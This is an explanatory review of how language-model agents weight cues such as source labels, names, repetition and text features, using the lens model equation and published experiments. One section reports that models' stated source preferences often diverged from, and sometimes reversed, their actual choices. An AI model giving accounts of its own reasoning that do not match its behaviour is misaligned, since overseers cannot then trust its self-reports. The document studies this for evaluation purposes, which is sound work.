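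All six language models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher. But when a ruler was removed from the image, five of them gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. The ideal weights depend on how well each model reads each cue, so comparing actual weights with them separates poor weighting from poor reading. The same test would work for two sources that report numbers, such as travel times, though this study didn't test that.

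Even with an outcome attached, G can differ between the two designs. The earlier agent that looks only at official labels had a G of 0.9 because labels and track records correlated at 0.9. In a factorial design that correlation is zero, so the agent's G is zero too. Both values are correct. The 0.9 predicts how well the agent will do on ordinary pages, and the zero shows that it ignores track records.

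### Does the choice of cases change the findings?

Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared people's cue weights under the two designs, and six of them reported differences. The most striking difference came from a study in which seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Each expert seemed to use 9 to 11 cues when rating 64 constructed descriptions, but fewer than three when rating photographs of real pigs.

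The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only eight photographs. A regression on eight cases can detect only the largest effects. When cues are correlated, it also tends to attribute the effects of several cues to just one. In another study, car buyers' weights on two cues differed between the designs, but both sets of weights predicted their ratings of additional cars equally well.

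Research on overconfidence gives clearer evidence that the choice of cases matters. In a 1991 experiment by Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, people answered a selected set of general-knowledge questions with average confidence of 66.7% and got 52.9% right. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, their average confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right. A later review of 130 data sets also found marked overconfidence on selected questions and close to none on representative ones, even after the reviewers allowed for difficulty.

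A test of source judgment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an official site is right 70% of the time when it disagrees with an amateur site. An evaluator who collects memorable conflicts may end up with a set in which the official site is right only half the time. An agent that always sides with the official site will score 50% on the test but be right 70% of the time in use, so the test will make the "official" label look uninformative.

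The evaluator can combine the two designs by computing G from a sample of real pages, then changing one cue in copies of some pages to check that the cue itself affects the agent's judgment. The evaluator should leave the edited copies out when calculating cue validity, because swapping labels at random destroys any relation between the labels and the truth. Brunswik accepted this kind of compromise in a 1937 study of how people judge faces, in which he and a colleague combined facial features factorially and left out the unrealistic faces.

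### Ratings, choices, probabilities and actions

| What to record | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A rating, for example from 0 to 100 | Graded, and fits the equation directly | May differ from what the agent does |
| A choice between two sources | Close to the decision in a real conflict | Carries little information per case |
| The probabilities of the answer tokens | Graded, with no random draw | Leaves out any reasoning the agent would write first |
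| An action, such as citing a page or calling a tool | The behaviour that matters in use | Also depends on cost, instructions and search rank |

When an agent chooses between two sources, each cue in the regression is a difference between them. In the ferry case, the resident's record is 30 percentage points better than the tourist board's, so the record cue is +30 for the resident. The criterion is which of the two was right.

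Schuster and colleagues measured source preference with token probabilities. They showed a language model two conflicting tables without sources and recorded the probability of the answer given by table A, then added the sources and recorded it again. If the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.70 when table A comes from a government office and table B from a private person, the source preference is 0.15. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for the content of table A.

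Differences in probability shrink near 0 and 1, even when a cue has the same effect on the odds. A cue that multiplies the odds by about 2.7 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. An evaluator who compares cues across questions of different difficulty should therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which increase by about 1 in both cases.

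Many of the 13 language models also strongly favoured the table in a particular position, whatever it contained, so Schuster and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. Averaging the choice probabilities over both orders keeps position bias from being mistaken for a source preference, but it also makes the real preference look weaker. Suppose an official label adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a table, while being first adds 1.4 and being second subtracts 1.4. The agent then chooses the official table 87% of the time when it comes first and 29% when it comes second, an average of 58%. Without the position bias, it would choose that table 62% of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the 0.5 exactly. In the real data, language models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

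The wording of the prompt also has some effect. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the answer letters A and B with 1 and 2, 12 of the 13 language models kept the same ranking of source types, and 10 kept it when the instruction was rephrased. A study that uses only one prompt can't separate the agent's weights from the effect of the prompt's wording.

In a variant of the experiment, the language models could also answer that the question can't be answered. Given two conflicting tables without sources, Qwen2.5-32B put 59% of its probability on that option and OLMo-2-32B put 0.2%. The order of source preferences stayed the same in most of the models, but a forced choice would have hidden how likely some of them were to choose neither table.

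Before interpreting a low weight, the evaluator should check that the agent recognizes the cue. An agent may give a cue no weight because it considers the cue worthless or because it never noticed it. Schuster and colleagues asked the language models whether each invented name belonged to a government body, a newspaper, a social media user or a private person, and the models were right at least 98% of the time. The models also read the tables without error, and when no sources were given, they chose the altered facts about as often as the original ones. These checks take little time and rule out several uninteresting explanations of a result.

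### How many cases

Regression can find patterns in pure noise. With k cues and n cases, a regression on random ratings explains, on average, k/(n − 1) of their variance. The highway study had ten cues and 40 roads, so random ratings would have produced an R_s of about 0.5. With 400 roads, R_s would have been about 0.16.

Testing an agent on too few cases tends to lower its estimated G. Agent B in the earlier example had perfect weights but very noisy ratings. If an evaluator tested it on 50 websites, its estimated G would average about 0.87, because noise in the ratings disturbs the estimated weights. With 500 websites, the average would be about 0.99. An evaluator with 50 cases could easily conclude that B's weights are slightly wrong when its only problem is inconsistency.

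Human studies have often been small by this standard. In the data that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people made 88 judgments each on average, and in a quarter of the environments they made 25 or fewer. An agent can rate thousands of sources without getting tired. Establishing the criterion takes the most work, since someone must check how reliable each source really is.

If two cues correlate at 0.9, estimating their separate weights takes about five times as many cases as it would for uncorrelated cues at the same precision. The estimate of G is less affected, because regressions that divide the weight differently between two near-identical cues still make similar predictions. For such cues, it is safer to report their joint weight than to try to say which one the agent uses. Leaving out correlated cues makes the statistics easier but the environment less realistic. In Karelaia and Hogarth's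 data, 62% of the laboratory environments had no correlated cues, while every field environment had some.

### Testing the weights on new cases

Cross-validation guards against fitting patterns that exist only in the sample. The evaluator divides the cases into, say, ten parts, fits the regressions to nine and predicts the tenth. This is repeated until every case has a prediction from regressions that never used it. Correlating these predictions with the actual ratings and outcomes gives less inflated values of R_s and R_e. Dhami and colleagues note that researchers often recommend cross-validating the weights captured from people's judgments but rarely do it.

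Cases from the same origin should stay in the same part. Laubrock's 300 chat messages came from 61 groups, each made up of a human message and the AI messages derived from it. He kept every group together so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. Similarly, all pages from one website should stay in the same part. The number of separate sites also limits how much we can learn from the sample, however many pages each site contributes.

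G can come out too high when the agent uses a valid cue that the evaluator hasn't listed, so that residual agreement (C) is positive. In the sample, the unlisted cue will correlate slightly by chance with some of the listed ones. This shifts the weights in both regressions in the same direction and makes them look better matched than they are. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't solve this, because both regressions are still fitted to the same cases. The evaluator can avoid the problem by fitting the criterion regression to one half of the sites and the judgment regression to the other half, then comparing their predictions on a common set.

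A simpler check is to fit a regression to the agent's ratings on some cases and correlate its predictions with the criterion on others. This correlation estimates G·R_e. Components estimated on different cases won't combine exactly into achievement.

### Yes-or-no judgments and outcomes

Many judgments of sources are yes-or-no. A claim is true or false, and the agent accepts or rejects a source. An evaluator can code yes as 1 and no as 0 and use the equation unchanged. The equation remains exact, but linear regression can predict impossible values, such as a probability of 1.2.

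Logistic regression avoids this by bending the weighted sum into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The bend changes the equation. Logistic predictions are not weighted sums of the cues, so the two averages that vanished in the original derivation can differ from zero, and the equation needs four terms:

r_a = (G·σ(P_e)·σ(P_s) + C₁·σ(P_e)·σ(U_s) + C₂·σ(U_e)·σ(P_s) + C₃·σ(U_e)·σ(U_s)) / (σ(Y_e)·σ(Y_s))

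σ is the standard deviation, Y_e is the criterion and Y_s is the judgment. P and U are again the predictions and remainders. C₃ is the residual agreement, as before. C₁ and C₂ are the correlations between one side's predictions and the other side's remainders. With two linear regressions, C₁ and C₂ are zero and the formula reduces to the usual equation.

Robert Hamm and Huiqin Yang, writing in the Brunswik Society's newsletter, compare four versions on data from nurses who judged whether patients were at risk. The first uses linear regression for both the judgments and the outcomes, and the second uses logistic regression for both. The third replaces each yes-or-no judgment with a graded score that reflects the nurse's confidence, and the fourth combines these scores with a logistic regression of the outcomes. The logistic and confidence-based versions had advantages over linear regression,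 but the gains from the more general formula were small in the data sets examined so far. For evaluators, the number of cases and the choice of cues will usually matter more than which version they use.

Yes-or-no answers cause a bigger problem when the agent says yes too often or too seldom. Suppose half the sources are reliable and the agent accepts 90% of all sources. Even if it accepts every reliable one, its achievement is only 0.33. Collecting a graded rating or confidence score with each decision would show whether the threshold is the only problem.

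The four-term formula can also compare two responses from the same judge. Jason Beckstead has used it to study clinicians who rated patients' risk and then decided whether to act. The clinicians differed in how closely their decisions followed their ratings, and this had little or nothing to do with how accurate the ratings were. An agent's ratings of sources are therefore a poor substitute for a record of which sources it relies on.

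### Asking for the weights or inferring them

Asking an agent which cues it relies on would take much less work than inferring the weights from hundreds of judgments. Schuster and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking the 13 language models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no conflicting facts in view. They compared the answers with the preferences the same models had shown when choosing between conflicting facts. The comparison covered 15 contrasts per model, such as newspaper against private person or older person against younger, for a total of 195 cases. For each contrast, they used 1,000 pairs of sources in both orders and 20 wordings of the question.

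In 139 of the 195 cases (71%), the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38 cases (19%), the stated preference and the behaviour were both significant but in opposite directions. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible.

The stated preferences are stronger because the sources are the only thing to go on in the direct question, whereas in the conflict they compete with the content of the tables and their position. The two scales also differ, so the sizes of the preferences aren't really comparable. The reversals are more serious, because a change of scale can't reverse a preference. Many of them occurred where a language model's behaviour had differed from the others', and the stated preferences agreed more across language models than the behaviour did (0.77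 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). A questionnaire would therefore have made the 13 models look more alike, and more conventional, than they are in use.

Dhami and colleagues report that, across reviews of the research, people's accounts of their own policies also tend to differ from the weights inferred from their judgments. The account can still be accurate when this happens. If two cues are highly correlated, a regression may assign nearly all the weight to one even though the judge truthfully reports using both.

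*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tests more directly whether language models can describe how they weight attributes when making choices. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make 100 kinds of choice according to weights the researchers had set. Each kind of choice had five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat. Because the weights came from the training, the models couldn't report them correctly just by guessing what most people care about.

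The reported weights correlated with the weights that drove the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations. The reports were therefore informative, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. The attributes were also explicit features of the options. Reports may be less accurate for influences that an agent never names, such as the polish of a page's prose.

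The weights in the equation should come from behaviour, but stated weights are still worth collecting because they can help explain a bad result. An agent that rates track record as the most important cue but then follows the label needs a different remedy from one that rates labels as more valid.

### Checklist for a sound study

1. Name the criterion, ask the agent about that same criterion, and get outcomes for every source, including those the agent rejects.
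2. Define the environment, and sample real cases from it to measure cue validity and G.
3. Use copies with one cue changed to test whether that cue moves the judgment.
4. Confirm that the agent can recognise each cue.
5. Vary the order and wording, start each case in a fresh context, and repeat some cases exactly to measure noise.
6. Record a graded judgment as well as the action.
7. Plan for hundreds of cases if there are more than a few cues, and more if the cues are correlated.
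8. Test the regressions on sites they haven't used, and fit the two sides to different sites when estimating G.
9. Report G, R_s, R_e and C along with achievement, and keep the agent's stated weights separate from the inferred ones.

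## Do the weights match what predicts the truth?

Only one published study appears to have computed matching (G) for language models. Laubrock applied the lens model equation to judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a chat message and whether a hotel review is genuine. He also tested judgments of true and false statements, but without the equation. The models judged texts, not sources or collaborators, so the values of G may not hold for judgments of reliability. They do show that several language models used valid cues in the wrong direction, a fault that the human averages (0.71 with more than three cues) would not suggest.

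### The texts and the measurements

For the chat task, psychology students wrote short German messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote counterparts on the same topics. The two kinds differed in length, so Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words. This left 61 human and 239 AI messages. People can do this task. In a separate experiment, there was an 82% chance that human readers found a random AI message more AI-like than a random human one.

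The six language models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Laubrock compared two versions of each model. The first is the base model, which has only learned to continue text. The second has also had post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations.

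The prompt asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock scored each judgment as the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch", averaged over both orders of the options. He needed a graded score because the one-word answers hardly varied. Across his three collections of texts, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

He then fitted one regression to predict the true authorship and another to predict each model's scores, both from 34 text properties such as sentence length and readability. For the reviews, he did the same with 15 cues. He computed every term of the equation but reports only R_e and G.

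| | Chat messages | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 300 | 1,600 |
| Cues | 34 | 15 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Predictability on new cases | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Matching (G) of the answers | −0.61 to 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| Matching (G) of classifiers trained on internal states | 0.69 to 0.78 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| R_s, C and r_a | not reported | not reported |

For the chats, the cross-validated R_e of 0.40 is the better estimate, because without cross-validation, a regression with 34 cues and 300 messages would reach about 0.34 even on random outcomes.

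The reported measure closest to achievement is d′, which is how far apart a judge's scores for the two kinds of text are, in standard deviations. It is 0 when the judge guesses and negative when the judge tends to rank the texts in the wrong order.

### Valid cues used backwards

| Language model | G after post-training | d′ of the base model | d′ after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.72 |
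| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (after supervised fine-tuning) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B (after supervised fine-tuning) | +0.37 | −0.07 | +0.38 |

A G of zero means that an agent's use of the cues is unrelated to their validity. When G is negative, the cases with the highest predictions from the agent's regression tend to have the lowest predictions from the best regression.

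In the website example, the best weights were 0.6 for track record, 0.3 for the official label and 0 for polish. Suppose a third agent has weights of −0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, so it marks sites down for good records and official labels. Its G is −0.51 and its achievement is −0.21. Perfect consistency would lower its achievement to −0.34, because the agent would then apply its bad policy every time. Reversing all its ratings would raise its achievement to +0.21, so the ratings contain useful information.

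In the chats, the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, a more varied vocabulary and longer sentences. The human messages had more adjectives, proper nouns and long words. But most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the "AI" score rose from −0.04 before post-training to 0.24 after. The Qwen3 base model already had a G of −0.53, while the other base models had values between −0.28 and −0.04.

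Without R_s, it is hard to tell how much of Qwen3's failure the 34 cues explain. If the scores follow bell curves, its d′ of −0.80 corresponds to an achievement of about −0.31. If R_s were close to 1, the cues would contribute between −0.24 and −0.34, depending on which R_e is used. A lower R_s would shrink that contribution, and features outside the list would have to account for part of the failure. If Qwen3 also uses those features backwards, the reported G may be somewhat too negative, because both regressions were fitted to the same messages.

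Laubrock suggests that the models may rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing. Earlier AI assistants wrote formal, impersonal prose, but current ones can imitate a group chat. His results on another set of texts, 238 textbook summaries, make this explanation look incomplete. The AI summaries were more formal than the human ones, so the stereotype should have helped, yet four of the six post-trained models had a d′ at or below zero. He did not compute G for the summaries, so the cues behind those answers are unknown.

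The validity of these cues reverses between kinds of text. Classifiers that learned to recognise AI-written news from word frequencies alone ranked the chats the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.53. Similarly, Laubrock's fine-tuning on correctly labelled news texts, described earlier, raised OLMo 2's d′ to 2.18 on newspaper articles but lowered it to −0.58 on the chats. After this training, the model's scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with those of a classifier that had learned to recognise AI-written news from the base model's internal states. After training with random labels, the correlation was 0.04. A G measured on news sites may therefore not hold for forums.

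Nobody else can check the chat results directly. The students have not yet been asked to agree to publication, and the newspaper and textbook material is confidential or under copyright. The hotel reviews are public.

### An invalid cue used and a valid one ignored

The reviews describe 20 hotels in Chicago. Guests wrote half of the reviews, and paid crowd workers who had never stayed at the hotel wrote the other half. Each half contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. People judge these reviews at close to chance. The language models also judged them at close to chance, with d′ between 0.00 and 0.86, while a classifier using word frequencies reached a d′ of 2.44.

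After post-training, all four models in the lens analysis treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail barely predict truthfulness (validity 0.03). The models ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (−0.33). Fake reviews contained more of these pronouns, perhaps because people who invent a stay write more about themselves.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found a similar reliance on detail in the reasoning that language models gave when judging whether people were lying. The models classified 19 cases as truthful because of specific details, and 7 of those were deceptive. Detail may still have had some validity in that material, since the other 12 judgments were right, but its validity has to be measured for each kind of text. The models also tended to treat vagueness as a sign of lying, though honest people are often vague about things they remember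 poorly.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) suggests that language models misjudge deception partly because of what they assume about it. A language model proposed general signs of fake reviews, and the researchers tested them against data. The signs worked best when the model derived them from words already known to predict deception, and less well when it relied on its prior knowledge.

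The reviews also show that G can be high when judgments are poor. Before post-training, Gemma 3 4B had a G of 0.83 but a d′ of only 0.45. The base models mostly judged positive reviews to be truthful and negative ones to be fake. Sentiment has no validity as a cue here, but it accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments. G could not reflect this main influence, because sentiment was not among the 15 cues and Laubrock had adjusted those cues to remove differences between positive and negative reviews. Post-training largely removed the reliance on sentiment in five of the six models, but Gemma 3 4B's G fell to 0.26 and its d′ to 0.08. In Qwen3, G rose from 0.17 to 0.53 and d′ from 0.06 to 0.50.

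### Encoded in the model, misread in the answer

A poor G does not show whether the language model failed to pick up a cue or picked it up and used it wrongly. Laubrock separates these possibilities with two lenses. The first covers encoding, from cues to internal states, and the second covers readout, from internal states to the answer.

Laubrock tested the encoding with probes, the classifiers trained on internal states. On the chats, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35. With the plain prompt, OLMo 2's own answers reached 0.38 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.28 at the end of post-training, and no other model's final version scored above zero. The probes also had a high G, from 0.69 to 0.78, but Laubrock trained them on the correct answers, so they were bound to weight the cues roughly as the truth requires. Their G shows only that the internal states contain the cues, not that the model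 judges well.

The information may also be superficial. A classifier that used word frequencies and no language model reached a d′ of 1.73 on the same chats. A probe can also find information that the model never uses to produce its answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* reports a related gap in behaviour, where a model may identify a cue that has little influence on its decision.

To find out where the judgment goes wrong, Laubrock swapped internal states between two versions of the same model as they read the same prompt. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. When he gave the fine-tuned version the base model's states for the words of the summary, halfway through the network, its d′ stayed near zero, at −0.11. When he instead transferred the states for the question and answer cue that follow the summary, d′ rose to 0.41. By that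 depth, the difference between the versions lay in how they used the summary when processing the question.

The division is less clear in earlier layers, where the states for the summary itself carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning can therefore change the first lens as well as the second.

### Post-training worsened one judgment and repaired another

Post-training lowered sensitivity to authorship (d′) by an average of 0.34 across the six models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The decline appeared in 14 of 18 comparisons, each covering one model and one collection of texts. The average decline was 0.29 when Laubrock averaged over three wordings of the prompt. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording, so the average is better supported than the result for any one model.

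Wrong assumptions about the cues explain part of the failure. With 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, d′ on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions, but two examples hardly helped. Even with 16, the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 ranked the chats the wrong way round and remained less accurate than their base models.

For negated statements, the effect went in the other direction. Laubrock asked the models whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. The answers of some base models did not:

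| Language model | d′ of the base model's answers | d′ after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 (the maximum) |

Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, which suggests the problem was that the probe picked up only whether the city and country belonged together. After fine-tuning, it ranked them correctly. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

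In OLMo 2, the repair was mostly a change in how the model encoded negated statements, not in the readout. Copying the fine-tuned version's states for the statement alone into the base model, about a third of the way through the network, produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's later layers could therefore already use the new encoding correctly.

The training data may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same pattern. A keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, and the match between the training data and the judgments doesn't prove that these examples caused the repair. The experiment with news texts is stronger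 evidence that labelled examples can set the direction of a judgment, though it did not reproduce the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2. The models tested were all fairly small, and larger ones may not make the same mistakes.

### Close relatives of G

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compares a language model's weights with a standard using cosine similarity instead of G. Cosine similarity multiplies the paired weights, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. This is the calculation used earlier for the two invented agents, and it equals G when the cues are standardised and uncorrelated. When the cues are correlated, the two measures can differ greatly. For example, the earlier agent that looks only at official labels when only track record matters has a G of 0.9 but a cosine similarity of 0.

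Weller and Barkett gave ten language models summaries of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, described by 45 yes-or-no cues, and compared the models' cue weights with the court's using cosine similarity. The similarity ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Across models and prompts, it had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. Some correlation is expected because both the target weights and the correct answers came from the court's decisions.

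On German consumer credit decisions, five models had cosines between −0.25 and 0.06. They agreed with the recorded decisions 44% to 54% of the time, while a regression on the same cues reached 71.5%. The models' own decisions were highly predictable from the cues, so, like agent A, they applied a poorly matched policy fairly consistently.

However, both tests used past decisions as the standard, so a better match would not always be an improvement. The credit decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers, and a model could score low partly because it relied less on those attributes. An evaluator who compares source judgments with the choices of past editors or librarians would face the same problem.

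Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 language models to judge pairs of answers to the same question. The models compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and separately chose an overall winner. Excluding two models with severe position bias, even models that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weight the attributes, although they agreed less often on some important ones, such as factual accuracy.

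Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its weights with ones fitted to reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on new cases rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The gain can't all be attributed to better-matched weights, because a fitted formula also removes the judge's inconsistency. Many of the labels record human or AI preferences, so higher agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean the judgments are more accurate.

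Their results also show why cosine similarity is a poor substitute for G when there are many cues. Among four judges examined in detail, the cosine between the judge's own weights and the best weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, and the most accurate judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had the lowest value. With 87 attributes, many of them overlapping, two quite different sets of weights can favour the same answers. G would reflect that agreement because it compares the predictions. *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments*, a conference talk by Petrasch, proposed an extended lens model for comparing the cues that people and language models use, but the published abstract gives no values of G.

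## Names, labels and descriptions as cues to sources and tools

A search result gives an agent little more than a title, a few lines of text and a web address, so the name in the address is often the first cue to reliability and sometimes the only one. In several experiments from 2026, changing only the name changed the same language model's choices. But preferring a label is an error only if the model gives it more weight than its validity justifies, and most of these experiments measured only the weight.

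### How much weight a name deserves

The right weight depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose an agent compares hotel listings using two standardised cues: how well the listing's text fits the request, and the reputation of the booking site. The hotel's real suitability correlates at 0.8 with the text and at 0.6 with the site's reputation, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.75. (The numbers are invented.) On its own, reputation is a good cue. But when the agent can also read the text, the best weight on reputation is

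(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0

Reputable sites do better here only because more of their listings fit the request, and the agent can already see whether a listing fits. If the text is missing, the best weight on reputation rises to 0.6. An agent that always uses 0.6 therefore gives reputation too much weight when the text is available.

Tests in which two offers differ only in name also reveal little about how much weight an agent gives the name. A sensible agent picks the better-reputed offer every time, however small the difference in reputation, so a selection rate of 100% could come from a tiny weight applied consistently. To find out whether the weight is too large, a test has to set the name against something of known value, such as a better fit to the request.

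### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues invented every source in their test of conflicting facts, so that none would appear in the training data of the 13 language models. The newspapers had typical American titles with fictional place names, and the government agencies included the civil registry of a fictional town. The social media accounts had random words and digits for names, and the private individuals had common first names and surnames.

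All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over a fact without one. Overall, the models ranked governments first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Personal details mattered much less, though most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, women and older people.

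The ranking does not show whether the models give official sources too much weight, and some may give them too little. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, government sources gained only 3.4 percentage points over social media users. If government agencies were right in 80% of conflicts with social media users, a well-calibrated model's preference for them would rise by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. Position bias, which weakens measured preferences, may explain part of the shortfall.

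The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Newer agents that reason before answering may weight the same labels differently.

### When a weaker source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then compared the highest-ranked type of source with the lowest-ranked. One table came from a government agency, and the conflicting information came from social media users in one of three arrangements.

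| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| The same two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media version, whether the copies came from two accounts or one. When two accounts shared a single table, the models kept choosing the government's version.

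It can be reasonable for an agent to believe two social media accounts that agree with each other over a government agency that contradicts them. Suppose the agency is right 75% of the time and each account 65%, their errors are independent, and only two answers are possible. The odds that the accounts are right are then (0.65/0.35)² × (0.25/0.75) = 1.15, slightly better than even. If each account is right only 60% of the time, the odds fall to 0.75 and the agent should believe the agency.

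A second copy of the same table from the same account adds no evidence, so its validity is zero by construction, yet it moved the models' preferences by 30 points. In Gemma 3 4B, repetition moved the preference by 33.2 points, about ten times the model's original preference for the government. In the two-account results, the models also responded differently to two arrangements that offered the same evidence and differed only in layout. These are the clearest errors in the label experiments, and finding them required no outcome data.

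Most models also preferred a table that appeared repeatedly without a source to one that appeared once with a source. People show a related weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat ten differently worded articles based on one press release.

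### Familiar names in and out of context

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models, most of them small, respond to the real names of sources. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning and attached a different publisher to each. They did the same with research papers and journals, and with product descriptions and online shops. The model then picked the better item in each pair, for example the story with the higher journalistic standards. A name's score is the share of its comparisons that it won.

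The larger models had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on which sources to favour. To test whether models simply favour names that often appear next to words of praise, Khan and colleagues counted how often news outlets appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts but ranked high.

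The weight models gave a name also depended on the topic. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A good judge would use names this way too, because a medical journal's reputation is poor evidence about computer vision. Computer vision papers are also unusual in medical journals, so the 19% matters less in practice than the 96%.

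Some of the models' preferences are harder to defend. For papers in computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above a specialist conference on machine translation. They also inferred different prestige from "K years old" and "established in year Y", although both phrases give the same information. Follower counts had inconsistent effects, and some models favoured sources with fewer followers. Only the h5-index, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, consistently shifted preferences in the expected direction.

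An agent also has to recognise a source before the source's reputation can affect its judgement. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the organisation's handle on the social network X. Models generally treated different forms of a name alike if the forms looked similar. This helps them recognise genuine variants, but it could also lead them to trust an impostor whose name resembles a trusted one.

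Khan and colleagues then tested models on real articles, giving them three stories for each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, models chose right-leaning stories more often under left-leaning or centrist names. The names therefore influenced the choice directly, but it is unclear whether they should have, because the researchers had no independent measure of the articles' accuracy.

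### Matched items in live search

Real search results differ in quality as well as in name. If an agent selects more listings from Booking.com than from Expedia, the reason may simply be that Booking.com's listings fit the requests better. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, dealt with this problem by matching. They gave 12 agents, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. The agents searched the live web, saw up to ten results with titles, extracts and addresses, and selected as many as they liked. The researchers then compared the results in four steps:

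1. A separate language model read each title and extract, with the site's name and address removed, and recorded which of the user's requirements the result met. It agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.
2. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements of the same request.
3. They rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, and ran the agent on each rotation.
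4. For each position, they compared the agent's decision about one item of the pair when it stood there with its decision about the other item when that one stood there.

A site could still look good because its rivals happened to be unpopular. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry method, a standard way of rating competitors from the results of paired contests. Each site gets a rating, β. When the agent compares items from sites i and j, it can select only i's item, select only j's, or treat both alike. The probabilities of these results are in the proportions

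exp(β_i) : exp(β_j) : ν·exp((β_i + β_j)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. A site's preference score is the expected difference in selection rate between its items and those of an average site, which has a β of 0. Suppose a site has an exp(β) of 2.25 and ν is 4. The proportions are then 2.25 : 1 : 6. The agent selects only that site's item 24.3% of the time and only the average site's item 10.8% of the time, so the site's score is +13.5 points.

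All 12 agents preferred some sites and avoided others in each kind of search. They also mostly agreed on which.

| Site | User's request | Lowest and highest score among the 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +11 to +25 |
| Amazon | Products | −6 to +27 |
| YouTube | Products | −35 to −12 |
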